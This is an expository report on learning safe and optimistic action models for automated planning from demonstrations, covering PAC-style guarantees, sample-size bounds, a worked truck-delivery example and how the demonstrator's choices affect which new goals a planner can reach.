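# When planners learned from demonstrations reach new goals, and how the source of the demonstrations matters

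## Planning problems, demonstrations and what a guarantee promises

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a course of action that leads from a given situation to a given goal. The program that searches for it, called a planner, normally works from a hand-written description of which actions exist in its world, when each is possible and what each changes. These descriptions are notoriously hard to write, so since the 1990s researchers have tried to learn them from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a person or another program solving problems in the same world. Other researchers skip the description and train a program to copy the recorded behavior directly. Either way, most of the goals that matter in use do not appear in the demonstrations. This report examines how often planners built from demonstrations reach new goals, and how much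 that depends on who or what produced the demonstrations.

### A truck, a package and three locations

A small example from Stern and Juba's *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. The truck can drive between any two locations, and it can load or unload the package wherever it is.

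A *fluent* is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment. This world has seven fluents, three for whether the truck is at A, B or C, and four for whether the package is at A, B, C or on the truck. A *state* assigns true or false to every fluent. That gives 128 combinations, but only 12 can occur, because the truck is always in one of three positions and the package in one of four.

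An *action* turns one state into the next. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects* are the facts it changes. An *action model* lists the preconditions and effects of every action. Here there are 12 concrete actions:

| Action | Number | Preconditions | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move from X to Y | 6 | truck at X | truck at Y, truck no longer at X |
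| Load at X | 3 | truck at X, package at X | package on truck, package no longer at X |
| Unload at X | 3 | truck at X, package on truck | package at X, package no longer on truck |

Whatever the effects leave out stays as it was. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 that most of this theory still uses, has a compact way to write this, which Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, set out. Let s be the set of facts that are true now, add(a) the facts that action a makes true and del(a) the facts that it makes false. If the preconditions of a all hold in s, the next state is

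s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a).

A *goal* is a set of facts that should hold at the end, such as "package at C". It can leave other facts open, such as where the truck ends up. A planning *problem* consists of a start state and a goal. Twelve start states and three delivery goals make 36 problems, and the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of fluents. In any world of realistic size, no collection of recorded demonstrations will contain them all.

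A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last state satisfies the goal. If the truck is at A, the package is at B and the goal is "package at C", one plan is to move to B, load the package, move to C and unload it. A *trajectory* records the states and actions that occur when a plan is carried out, as an alternating sequence ⟨s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ⟩. In this example it has five states and four actions. The number of steps is the *horizon*, usually written L or H.

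The *demonstrator* is whoever or whatever produced the trajectory. Stern and Juba have in mind, for example, a machine that a human operator controls manually. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) also allows for random exploration. Another common choice is a planning program that already has the correct action model.

A plan fixes all its actions in advance, which works when outcomes are certain. Suppose loading fails one time in ten and leaves the package on the ground. The four-step plan then reaches its goal only 90 percent of the time. A *policy*, a rule that picks an action for each state, can load the package again if it is still on the ground. With one retry allowed, it succeeds 99 percent of the time.

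In *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, Juba and Stern (2022) measure a policy in such worlds by its goal-achieving probability. This is the total probability of all goal-reaching trajectories that the policy can produce from the start state.

### Two ways to miss a goal

A planner with a learned action model can return a plan that fails in execution or, for nearly the opposite reason, return no plan when one exists.

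Plans fail when the learned model is too permissive. Suppose the model lacks the precondition "truck at B" for loading at B. The truck is at A, the package is at B, and the goal is to have the package on the truck. The planner returns a one-step plan, "load at B", which fails because the truck is still at A. A wrong effect can also make a plan fail, because every later step then starts from a state that differs from the predicted one.

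Missing plans come from a model that is too restrictive. Suppose the only recording is the four-step delivery above, in which the truck moves from A to B once, while the package is at B. The recording doesn't show whether "package at B" is a precondition of the move or just happened to be true, so a cautious learning method (the next section gives the rules) keeps it as a precondition. Now suppose that in a new problem the truck is at A with the package already on board, and the package should go to C. The truck could move from A to C and unload the package there. But the learned model has no move from A to C, because the recording has none, and it allows the move from A to B only while the package is at B. The planner therefore reports that it has no plan, which is called a *refusal*.

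Researchers treat the two failures as separate properties, safety and completeness. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, define a *safe action model* as follows. Write M for the true action model and M′ for the learned one. M′ is safe if, for every state s and action a,

a is possible in s under M′ ⟹ a is possible in s under M, and both models give the same next state.

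It follows step by step that any plan that works in M′ also works in reality. But safety alone is easy to achieve. A model with no actions is safe, and a cautious method produces this model from zero trajectories, but it solves only problems whose goal already holds at the start. So a proof of safety needs to come with a proof that the model still contains enough plans. A model is *approximately complete* when it still contains a solution for all but a small share of the problems that turn up.

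How much weight to put on each property depends on how much harm a failed plan does. Stern and Juba's motivating case is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and cannot stop to replan. In that case, a refusal is much better than a plan that fails halfway. In a video game, a failed plan may well be better than a refusal, and much of the earlier work on learning action models accepts failed attempts as a source of further data.

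### The form of the guarantee

"A small share of the problems that turn up" only means something relative to a source of problems. The *problem distribution* gives the probabilities with which start states and goals turn up. The *demonstration distribution* is the joint probability of a problem and of the trajectory that the demonstrator produces for it. The learner receives m independent draws from the demonstration distribution, which are its training sample, and builds a planner. Then someone draws a new problem. The guarantee reads:

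*With probability at least 1−δ over the training sample, the planner solves a new problem with probability at least 1−ε.*

In symbols, with S for the training sample and Π for the new problem:

Pr over S [ Pr over Π [ the planner learned from S solves Π ] ≥ 1−ε ] ≥ 1−δ.

The new problem has to be solvable. If only a share μ of problems has a solution, Stern and Juba's bound on the overall success rate becomes μ(1−ε). With μ at 80 percent and ε at 5 percent, the bound is 76 percent.

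The probability δ concerns the training trajectories, which are drawn once, while ε concerns the new problems, each of which is a fresh draw. Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 trajectories suffice for ε = δ = 5 percent in a version of the truck example where one general description covers all moves, one all loadings and one all unloadings. If a thousand teams each collected their own 324 trajectories in a copy of this world and learned a planner from them, on average at least 950 teams would end up with a planner that solves at least 95 percent of new problems. The remaining teams would have had unlucky samples, perhaps because the truck happened to start at A in nearly all of their runs. Their planners may refuse far more than 5 percent of new problems, and they will go on doing so because the data they learned from stays the same.

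The standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains why neither allowance can be zero. A random sample always has some chance of being unrepresentative, so δ must be above zero. Even a representative sample is finite and will miss some fine details of the distribution, so ε must be above zero too.

Lowering δ, which guards against an unlucky sample, takes far fewer extra trajectories than lowering ε, which extends coverage to rarer problems. In the bound of Juba and colleagues, the required number of trajectories grows in proportion to 1/ε but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. For their truck example, cutting δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the requirement from 324 to 402, while cutting ε by the same factor raises it to about 16,200.

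When outcomes are random or the demonstrator sometimes fails, succeeding with probability 1−ε may be impossible, so Juba and Stern compare the planner with the demonstrator instead. If the demonstrator succeeds with probability p, then with high probability over the training sample the planner succeeds with probability at least p−ε. For a demonstrator who always succeeds, p is 1 and the bound is again 1−ε.

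The number p averages over problems as well as over chance during execution. If half of all problems are impossible and the demonstrator solves 80 percent of the others, p is 0.4. The guarantee is then a success rate of at least 0.4−ε averaged over all problems, with no minimum for any particular problem.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The (ε, δ) form comes from a general theory of learning now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) studied programs that learn to recognize a concept from randomly drawn positive examples. The learned program had to meet two conditions with high probability: it never answers yes when the right answer is no, and it answers no on only a small share of the true cases. Planning has a similar asymmetry if "yes" means that an action is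 possible in a given state, because a wrong yes can make a plan fail, while a wrong no at most makes the planner refuse a problem.

Valiant illustrates the statistics with an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S kinds, in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) random draws, the probability is greater than 1−1/h that the kinds not yet drawn make up at most 1/h of the marbles. For 12 kinds and h = 100, this comes to about 3,300 draws. Some kinds may still be missing. A kind that accounts for one marble in a million probably won't have been drawn, but it will also hardly ever come up later.

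For much the same reason, no finite set of trajectories can guarantee success on every problem. Stern and Juba point out that, however many trajectories there are, some action may never appear, or may appear in so few kinds of state that its preconditions stay unclear. Suppose one trajectory in a thousand includes loading at C, and the learner treats each of the 12 concrete actions separately. The chance that m independent trajectories all lack this action is 0.999 to the power m. This chance never reaches zero, though it falls from 74 percent for 300 trajectories to 5 percent for 3,000.

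A safe planner that lacks the action must refuse any problem that requires it. These refusals stay well within an ε of 5 percent if such problems are as rare in use as they were in training. The bound no longer applies if the problems become common after deployment, which is the simplest case of distribution shift.

### What the guarantees rest on

Every theorem of this kind assumes something about each of the following:

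- **The draw of the trajectories.** Stern and Juba assume independent draws from one fixed demonstration distribution. They put no condition on the demonstrator's style, so the runs may come from a sophisticated planning program or from a human expert, but every run has to reach its goal. Juba and Stern, in the work on random outcomes, also admit runs that fail.
- **The source of future problems.** The new start states and goals come from the same distribution as those in the training sample. The individual problems can be new.
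- **The kind of world.** Juba, Le and Stern assume that each action has one certain outcome, that its preconditions are a plain list of facts, and that its effects do not depend on further circumstances. Juba and Stern allow chance, but for most of their analysis they require that the facts an action may change do so independently of each other.
- **The content of the recordings.** In all three of these papers the learner sees the complete state before and after each action, and the action's name. Núñez-Molina and colleagues give their learner much less: sequences of actions from random walks, with information about which actions were possible and no states at all. They test by experiment, in five planning domains, whether the resulting models support planning.

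## Learning a model whose plans cannot fail

The cautious method of Stern and Juba takes only a few lines to state. It cuts every trajectory into steps ⟨s, a, s′⟩, where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it, and sorts the steps by action. For each action it starts with every possible fact as a precondition and with no effects. Then it goes through the recorded steps of that action and corrects both lists:

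- A fact that is missing from s cannot be a precondition, because the action worked without it. The learner deletes it from the preconditions.
- A fact that is missing from s but present in s′ must be an effect, because nothing else could have changed it. The learner adds it to the effects.

An action that never occurs in the recordings keeps every candidate precondition, including both "truck at A" and "truck at B". No state satisfies both, so the action never appears in a plan. After the first recorded use of an action, its only remaining preconditions are facts that were true in the state where it was taken. Later uses can only remove preconditions from that list.

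Stern and Juba also write the rules as bounds on the true preconditions pre(a) and the true effects eff(a). The intersections and unions run over all recorded steps ⟨s, a, s′⟩ of the action a:

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ ⋂ s

⋃ (s′ \ s) ⊆ eff(a) ⊆ ⋂ s′

A state here lists which facts are true and which are false, so eff(a) includes the facts that the action makes false as well as those it makes true. The upper bound on the preconditions holds because every actual precondition was present each time the action worked. The lower bound is the empty set because any fact that was present each time may have been there by coincidence. Every observed change is an effect, and every effect must be present in each state that follows the action.

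Many action models fit between these bounds. The cautious learner takes the largest possible set of preconditions, ⋂ s, and the smallest possible set of effects, ⋃ (s′ \ s).

### Three recordings of the truck

Juba and colleagues describe three recordings in the truck example:

| Recording | Start | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T₁ | truck at A, package at B | move to B, load, move to C, unload |
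| T₂ | truck and package at A | load, move to B |
| T₃ | truck and package at A | move to B, move to C |

Stern and Juba describe a state in this world by two variables, the place of the truck (A, B or C) and the place of the package (A, B, C or on the truck). With that description, the learned preconditions develop as follows:

| Action | After T₁ | After T₁ and T₂ | After all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
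| Move from A to B | truck at A, package at B | truck at A | truck at A |
| Move from B to C | truck at B, package on truck | truck at B, package on truck | truck at B |
| Load at A | (unusable) | truck at A, package at A | truck at A, package at A |
| Load at B | truck at B, package at B | truck at B, package at B | truck at B, package at B |
| Unload at C | truck at C, package on truck | truck at C, package on truck | truck at C, package on truck |

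T₁ is the earlier four-step delivery. T₁ alone gives the move from A to B a superfluous precondition, "package at B". In T₂ the truck makes the same move with the package on board. The states before the two moves share only "truck at A", so "package at B" is no longer a precondition. T₃ likewise removes the superfluous precondition of the move from B to C.

After T₁ alone, the planner could not solve the problem in which the truck is at A with the package on board and must deliver it to C. Adding T₂ makes the problem solvable. There is still no direct move from A to C, but the truck can move to B, move to C and unload. Although no demonstrator ever carried a package from A to C, the planner can form this plan by joining a piece of T₂ to a piece of T₁.

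The planner can use an action in a state that no recording contains. With the truck at A and the package at C, the model learned from all three recordings allows the move to B. This is correct, because the move has worked with the package at A, at B and on the truck, so it cannot require the package to be in any one place. But this inference depends on the two-variable description, where a precondition on the package must name a single place. With seven separate true-or-false fluents, "package not at C" would also be a possible precondition. It held in every recorded move from A to B, so the learner would keep it as a precondition, and the model would not allow the move.

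Juba and colleagues learn more from the same recordings by learning one general description for each kind of action. A precondition can then mention only the objects that the action involves, which for a move are a truck and two locations. This rules out preconditions about the package, so T₃ alone is enough to learn every move, including the one from A to C, which was never demonstrated. In their tests on twelve standard planning domains, one or two recordings were enough to recover the true model. The method also has to assume that all trucks obey the same rules, and likewise all locations.

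### Why the plans work

A safe model allows an action only in states where it is possible, and predicts the right next state. If the learned model allows action a in state s, then s contains every learned precondition of a. These include all the true preconditions, so a is possible in s.

When the model predicts the next state, it never includes a change that doesn't happen, because every learned effect is a true effect. The remaining concern is a true effect f that the learner has missed.

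Since a makes f true, f was present after every recorded step of a. If f had been missing before any of these steps, the learner would have added it to the effects. So f was also present before every recorded step and is still a precondition. The model therefore allows a only in states where f already holds, so making f true again changes nothing.

For example, suppose that moving the truck also switches on its headlights, and that the headlights were already on in every recording. The learner doesn't discover this effect, but it keeps "headlights on" as a precondition for moving the truck. The planner therefore never moves the truck while the headlights are off, so no move in its plans can switch them on unexpectedly.

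Aineto and Scala (2024) prove a general version of this step in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*. If two models both fit the recordings and only one lists f as an effect of a, then f is a precondition of a in the cautious model.

A model can fit all the recordings and still be unsafe. Juba and colleagues give the example of a model with the right effects but no preconditions. It fits every recording that the true model could produce, but it also allows the truck to load a package that is at the other end of the map.

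### What the proof needs

The proof uses no probabilities, and it doesn't depend on how the demonstrator chose the problems or actions, or on whether the runs reached their goals. A demonstrator who never visits C, or who picks runs to mislead, can leave the learner with unnecessary preconditions and missing actions, and the planner will then return no plan for more problems. But no selection of recorded steps can make a plan fail, as long as every step really happened as recorded.

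The start states and goals of later problems can also come from any source, and any plan the planner returns will still work. Sampling assumptions are needed only to determine how many trajectories the learner must see before refusals become rare.

The proof assumes that the records are accurate and that the rules of the world stay the same. If a new rule later bars trucks carrying a package from location B, the learned model still allows them to move there, and plans that include such a move fail.

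Each action's outcome must also be certain. If loading works nine times out of ten and the recordings contain only successes, the learner lists "package on truck" as a guaranteed effect, and about one in ten later loadings will fail. *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2026) gives a different learner for uncertain outcomes, which permits an action only in states where its model of the outcomes is accurate.

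The learner must see every fact correctly. Learning when some facts are hidden takes different methods and more data. If the record omits "truck at B" even once from the state before a loading at B, the learner deletes a true precondition and never restores it. Juba and colleagues believe the method can be adapted to random misreadings if their rates are known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. If outcomes are random too, and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think safe learning is probably impossible. The learner could not tell a true precondition that the sensors sometimes miss from a fact that tends to accompany the action but isn't required for it.

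The learner must also be able to tell which action caused a change. In *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*, Mordoch, Karat and colleagues study teams whose members act at the same time, so any member's action may have caused a given change. Their learner leaves an action out of the model until other recordings show what that action does.

Finally, the preconditions must be a list of facts that all have to hold. Suppose loading needs a ramp or a crane, and one recording shows loading with only a ramp while another shows it with only a crane. The learner deletes both facts from the preconditions and then allows loading with neither. Juba and colleagues suggest treating "ramp or crane" as a single candidate fact, along with every other such combination up to a fixed size. This restores safety if the true preconditions have that form, but it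 needs more recordings.

Some violations show up in the data. Aineto and Scala's learner tracks all models that fit the recordings, and if none is left, either the data are noisy or the world is not of the assumed kind. This happens, for instance, when the package ends up on the truck after one recorded loading but stays on the ground after another. The ramp-and-crane mistake is harder to catch because a model without preconditions is compatible with any set of successes. Only a recorded failure can reveal that the learner has deleted too many preconditions.

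### Why a cleverer learner could not refuse less

The cautious model stays safe by ruling out plans, including some that anyone who knows how trucks work would expect to succeed. Still, Juba and colleagues proved that no other safe model supported by the recordings permits more plans.

The theorem is about models that can be proved safe from the recordings, meaning they would be safe whichever of the models that fit the recordings is the true one. The true action model is safe and usually permits more plans than the learned one, but the recordings don't distinguish it from the other models that fit.

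Aineto and Scala's proof makes this precise. Call a triple ⟨s, a, s′⟩ a transition of a model if the model allows a in s and predicts s′. A provably safe model can contain only transitions that all fitting models share, since any fitting model might be the true one. The cautious model contains exactly these transitions. The safety proof holds for every fitting model, so they all share the cautious model's transitions. The cautious model is itself a fitting model, so it contains every transition they all share.

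For example, one model that fits T₁ requires the package to be at B before the truck can move from A to B, and another doesn't. A learner that allowed the move with the package on board would be guessing, although its guess about trucks would be correct.

Reducing refusals therefore requires either more recordings or stronger assumptions, such as that one general description covers all moves. Recordings of failed attempts don't help. A failure in state s shows that at least one precondition was missing there, but the cautious model requires everything that might be a precondition, so it already ruled out the action in s.

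### Learning from failures instead

Failures are much more useful to a learner that acts on a permissive model, rather than a safe one, and corrects it when an attempt fails. Walsh and Littman's learner, described in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions* (2008), works this way, starting with optimistic assumptions about preconditions and effects. Stern and Juba took their bounds from that paper and from earlier work by Xuemei Wang.

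A failure can help the learner identify a precondition. After T₁, the only candidate preconditions for loading at B are "truck at B" and "package at B". An optimistic learner treats neither as required, so its planner may try to load the package at B while the truck is still at A, and fail. Of the two candidates, only "truck at B" was missing, so it must be a precondition. Successes alone could not have established this, because they can only remove candidates.

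The cautious planner never returns a plan that fails, but it may return no plan at all. For an optimistic planner, the theory instead limits the number of failures before the planner becomes both sound and complete.

That number can be very large. Walsh and Littman show that, in general, no learner can acquire STRIPS actions efficiently from its own experience. For example, if a lock with 20 switches opens in only one setting, a learner may need about a million attempts, because each failure rules out just one setting. Efficient learning becomes possible if actions have few preconditions, or if a teacher supplies a worked solution on request. One recording of someone opening the lock shows the position of all 20 switches. So demonstrations matter to optimistic learners too, mainly where trial and error would take too long.

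Aineto and Scala's optimistic model contains every transition found in at least one model that fits the recordings. Its plans may fail, but if it yields no plan for a problem, the problem has no solution. When the cautious model yields no plan, the reason may just be that there were too few recordings. With enough recorded successes and failures, both models converge on the true one.

In *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning*, Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) introduce NOAM, a system that learns a safe and an optimistic model side by side. They tested it on nine planning domains that involve quantities, such as stocks of material. After 80 training problems per domain, the optimistic model solved at least as many test problems as the safe one in five domains and fewer in the other four.

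Which model solved more problems depended on the domain, with Driverlog and Pogo at the extremes. In Driverlog, a delivery domain, the optimistic model solved every test problem and the safe model solved 53 percent. The planner ran out of time on the other 47 percent, so none of those failures were refusals. In Pogo, a crafting task from the video game Minecraft, the optimistic model solved 24 percent of the problems and led to plans with impossible actions on the other 76 percent, while the safe model solved 81 percent.

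The optimistic model produced plans with impossible actions in seven of the nine domains, while the safe model produced none in any domain. But the proof does not cover rounding errors, which caused plans for 4 percent of the problems in one domain to miss their numeric goals.

One mistake in these experiments resembles the headlights example. An action in another Minecraft task adds four sticks to the player's stock. In training the player never had any sticks beforehand, so both models learned the effect as "set the number of sticks to four". This did no harm in the safe model, which allowed the action only when the stock was zero. The optimistic model lacked that condition, so it predicted the wrong number of sticks when the player already had some.

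For each new problem, NOAM tries the safe model first, then the optimistic one, and explores if neither leads to the goal. This worked better during training in most domains than the simpler variants that Mordoch, Benyamin and their co-authors tried. But in two domains, a variant that planned only with the optimistic model solved more problems. Their explanation is that a plan from the safe model contains only actions already certain to work, so carrying it out provides little information that could improve either model.

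## How the source of the demonstrations decides which problems can be solved

The cautious model is safe whoever made the demonstrations, but the demonstrations determine how many problems it can solve. To prove that refusals become rare, Stern and Juba therefore need an assumption that relates the demonstrations to the problems the planner will face later.

### Each problem comes with its own demonstration

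The demonstration distribution D is an unknown distribution over triples ⟨s_I, s_G, T⟩, where s_I is a start state, s_G is a goal and T is a trajectory from s_I to a state where s_G holds. The planner learns from m triples drawn independently from D. Its new problem is the start state and goal of one more triple drawn from D, without the trajectory. The planner must return a plan that works, except that with probability at most ε it may report that it found none.

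The trajectory in the new triple is hidden, and nobody has to record it. It represents what the demonstrator would have done if asked to solve the new problem.

D can be any distribution, so the proof doesn't depend on who solves the problems or how well. Stern and Juba allow an adversary who picks, for each problem, the trajectory that is worst for the learner. Suppose the adversary never drives from A to C directly but always goes through B. A learner that treats each move separately will never be able to use the direct move. But every recorded trip from A to C includes the detour, so if such trips are common, the planner learns the detour and uses it to solve new problems, although its plans are longer than necessary. The adversary can't base its choice of trajectory on earlier recordings, because the draws are independent.

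The learner doesn't need to know the goals, since its rules concern only single steps, but the guarantee still depends on them. If someone drives the truck around at random, and we assign each run a goal that happens to be true at its end, the theorem applies only to new problems whose goals arise in the same way. A customer who orders only deliveries to C gets no guarantee if random runs rarely end with a delivery there.

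### Why the planner can solve most new problems

The proof shows that the hidden demonstration is very probably a plan in the learned model. The demonstration fails to be a plan there if it uses an action the learner has never seen, or if a superfluous precondition blocks one of its steps. Stern and Juba allow each of these failures in at most ε/2 of new problems, which is 2.5 percent in the truck example with ε = δ = 5 percent.

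The first problem is unseen actions. An action is rare if fewer than one in 480 trajectories contain it (480 is twice the number of actions divided by ε). There are 12 actions, so at most 12/480, or 2.5 percent, of demonstrations contain a rare one, and the learner can tolerate missing all the rare actions. But it needs to see every common action. The probability that m independent trajectories all lack a given common action is at most (1 − 1/480)^m. With 2,964 trajectories this is below 1/480, so the probability of missing any common action is below 2.5 percent.

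We call a set of learned preconditions bad if its superfluous preconditions would block a common action in more than 2.5 percent of demonstrations. The learner deletes any precondition that a training trajectory violates, so it can end up with a particular bad set only if that set blocks none of the m training trajectories. The probability that a given trajectory is not blocked is below 97.5 percent, so the probability that none of the m is blocked is below 0.975^m.

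That is the probability for one bad set, but there could be many. In the description with two variables, an action can require one of up to four values for each variable, or place no condition on it. With 12 actions, this gives 5^24, or about 6 × 10^16, possible sets. (Stern and Juba count 4^24, which leaves out the option of no condition.) The probability of ending up with any bad set is therefore at most 6 × 10^16 × 0.975^m. Because 0.975^m shrinks exponentially as m grows, about 1,700 trajectories bring this bound below 2.5 percent.

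So with probability at least 95 percent, the training demonstrations include every common action and the learned model has no bad preconditions. In that case, the hidden demonstration for a newly drawn problem has at least a 95 percent chance of containing no rare action and no blocked step. If it contains neither, the learned model allows each action in the state where the demonstrator would take it, and predicts the right next state because the model is safe. The hidden demonstration is therefore a plan in the learned model. The planner may find a different plan, which will also work. But the proof only shows that a plan exists, and a planner with a time limit may fail to find one.

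Stern and Juba cover both requirements with a single formula:

m ≥ (2 ln d · |A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ)).

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables and d is the largest number of values that any variable can take. For the truck example (|A| = 12, |X| = 2, d = 4), the result is about 7,258 trajectories, although 2,964 would be enough for both steps of the proof.

### From 7,258 trajectories to 324

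Juba and colleagues arrive at a much smaller number by learning one general description for each kind of action. Their bound is

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ)),

where N is the number of ways in which the general fluents can refer to the objects that an action involves. They count as follows for the truck example:

| Fluent | Move | Load | Unload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truck at location | 2 | 1 | 1 |
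| Package on truck | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A move involves one truck and two locations, so "truck at location" can refer to the place the truck leaves or the place it goes to. N is 6, which gives a bound of 324 trajectories. This value of N leaves out "package at location", although loading and unloading depend on it. Including it raises N to 8 and the bound to 412.

The proof again counts possible wrong models, but there are far fewer of them. The preconditions can require each of the six combinations to be true, require it to be false, or not mention it, and the effects can make it true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. This gives 3^12, or 531,441, models. Juba and colleagues also simplify the argument by treating an action that never occurs in the recordings as one whose preconditions never hold. Missing actions then block demonstrations just as superfluous preconditions do, so the proof no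 longer needs to handle rare actions separately or split ε into two halves.

In an example this small, this simplification accounts for most of the improvement. Changing only the proof, while keeping the 12 concrete actions separate, already reduces the requirement from 7,258 to about 840.

General descriptions make a much bigger difference when there are more objects. With ten locations instead of three, the truck has 110 concrete actions, and the 2017 formula requires about 149,000 trajectories. The 2021 bound stays at 324 because the description of a move still mentions one truck and two locations. The bound rises when the descriptions become more complex. For example, an action that involves five locations, together with a fluent that relates three locations, adds 5³ = 125 to N.

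The 2021 bound also assumes that the objects in each action are all different, which rules out, for example, a recorded move from A to A. Without this assumption, it can be unclear what an action does. Suppose a scanning action takes two packages, and in the only recording the same package fills both roles and ends up with a mark. The action might mark the first package, the second or both. A safe model therefore can't allow the action for two different packages unless both already have a mark.

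More recordings can show which package the action marks. If someone scans a marked package together with an unmarked one, in that order, and nothing changes, the action doesn't mark the second package, so it must mark the first. Juba and colleagues present an extended learner that makes such inferences and is still safe. But it has to split an action into several versions, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of open questions.

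### Problems that the demonstrator could not solve

Planning is hard, so a demonstrator will sometimes fail on a solvable problem, for instance because a planning program runs out of memory. In Stern and Juba's setting, such a problem produces no trajectory. Their bound on the overall success rate is still μ(1−ε), but μ is now the share of problems that the demonstrator can solve, rather than the share that are solvable. If 80 percent of all problems are solvable and the demonstrator solves 60 percent of all problems, the bound with ε = 5 percent is 57 percent instead of 76 percent.

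The theorem doesn't cover the other 20 percent. The planner may solve some of those problems by joining pieces of different recordings, as it did with the truck. It may never solve others, however many recordings it learns from. If the program always runs out of memory when the package starts at C, no recording will show a loading at C, and a learner that treats each loading separately will never allow one there. Solving problems where the package starts at C would then require a better demonstrator.

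Test results can be restricted in the same way. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* generated problems at random, kept only those that existing planners solved, and split them 80/20 into training and test sets. Its success rates therefore cover only problems that those planners could already solve with the correct action model.

Unsolvable problems also make refusals harder to interpret. Suppose that 80 percent of problems are solvable and that the planner solves 95 percent of these. It refuses the 20 percent of problems that have no solution and another 4 percent that do have one, so 4 of every 24 refusals, or one in six, are mistakes. Stern and Juba show how to choose ε to limit this proportion. Lowering it to one in 20 requires an ε of about 1.3 percent, which raises the 2021 bound in the truck example from 324 to about 1,230 trajectories.

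When nearly all problems are solvable, most refusals can be mistakes even if few problems are refused by mistake. For example, if 99 percent of problems are solvable and ε is 5 percent, up to 83 percent of refusals can be mistakes.

### Far fewer recordings in practice

Juba and colleagues recovered the true action model in twelve domains from the International Planning Competition. A planning program that had the true model produced the demonstrations. The researchers gave their cautious learner one recorded step at a time and stopped when its model was equivalent to the true one. One trajectory was enough in eleven domains, while Parking, which involves rearranging parked cars, took two. The number of steps ranged from one in a sliding-tile puzzle to 72 in the largest Parking problem. FAMA, an earlier learner without a safety guarantee, never needed fewer steps, and in one painting task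 it needed 52 where the cautious learner needed 16.

The bound is in the hundreds partly because it counts a whole trajectory as one draw, however much can be learned from it. A run that delivers ten packages contains at least ten loadings, and when the descriptions are general, each loading is evidence about every package and every place.

The bound also has to hold for every possible demonstrator, including one who rarely shows an important action. Suppose slightly more than 5 percent of problems require loading something, and the demonstrator loads only in those problems. A safe planner that has never seen loading then cannot solve more than 5 percent of problems. The probability of seeing no loading falls below 5 percent only after 59 independent trajectories, so one or two would not be enough for any safe learner. In the competition domains, however, one or two trajectories evidently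 contained every kind of action.

Juba and colleagues could tell when to stop because they had the true model to compare with the learned one, but someone who has only the recordings can't tell when the learned model is finished.

Stern, Lamanna and colleagues got more mixed results in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, where they gave the same learner ten trajectories in each of 20 competition domains. None of its plans failed. It solved all test problems in 13 domains and 80 or 90 percent in three more, but only 20 percent in Rovers, 10 percent in Elevators, and none in Nomystery and TPP. The low scores were mainly caused by unnecessary preconditions that require some fact to be false. Parking appears in both sets of tests, and in these tests 10 percent of its problems remained unsolved after ten trajectories. The two sets used recordings from different planners and different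 problems, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

A competing learner, OffLAM, assumes that no action requires a fact to be false. It solved every test problem in 18 domains, including the four that were hardest for the cautious learner, but all its plans failed in the remaining two. In one of these, Goldminer, an action makes a certain fact false, but no recording showed this happening. OffLAM missed the effect, so later steps in its plans were impossible. The cautious learner missed it too, but kept "this fact is false" as a precondition, as with the truck's headlights, and solved every problem.

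Stern and colleagues mixed different styles of demonstration. They solved 30 percent of the training problems with a planner that finds the shortest plan and the rest with a faster, greedy planner, and they inserted random actions. In their example, Barman, a domain about mixing drinks, a greedy plan may clean a used shot glass and then fill it, while an optimal plan refills it in a single action. If all the demonstrations were optimal, they might never include cleaning. Under the joint sampling assumption, this omission does little harm, since the hidden demonstration for a new problem would also refill the glass. It becomes a problem if later tasks require a clean glass more often.

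*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) compares three sources of data: random actions, runs from an expert planner that has the true model, and actions that the learner selected because its candidate models disagreed about the outcome. The selected actions led to much better models than random actions did, including when other learning methods used them. Within 100 actions, the learner did as well with its own data as with the expert's.

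In the same study, a safe learner given 100 expert actions solved every test problem in one domain but none in another, where its conditions were still too restrictive. The test problems involved more objects or longer plans than the training problems, so the sampling assumption did not hold.

### Runs that depend on one another

A learner that selects its own actions, such as Mordoch and colleagues' NOAM, doesn't receive independent draws, because each choice depends on what it has already recorded. Independence can also fail with an ordinary demonstrator. If a driver records 324 runs in one week while the road to C is closed, those runs reflect that week's conditions and aren't 324 independent draws from a year of deliveries.

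The steps within a run are always dependent, because each step starts where the last one ended. The theorems above allow for this by counting the whole run as one draw. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) aims to learn more from each run. A robot tries out skills such as picking up or pouring. A large AI model generates true-or-false descriptions of what the camera shows, and the system learns the skills' preconditions and effects in terms of those descriptions. It collects K episodes of n steps each and adjusts its choice of skills between episodes.

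The bound uses a number β(k) that limits how strongly two steps still depend on each other when they are k steps apart. The proof picks out steps at least k apart, treats them as independent and adds a penalty for the dependence that remains. An episode of n steps then counts as only m = ⌊n/k⌋ samples, so 100 steps with k = 10 count as ten. If |H| is the number of models that the system could learn, the average error is at most ε with probability at least

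1 − |H| · (e^(−Kmε) + K(m−1)β(k)).

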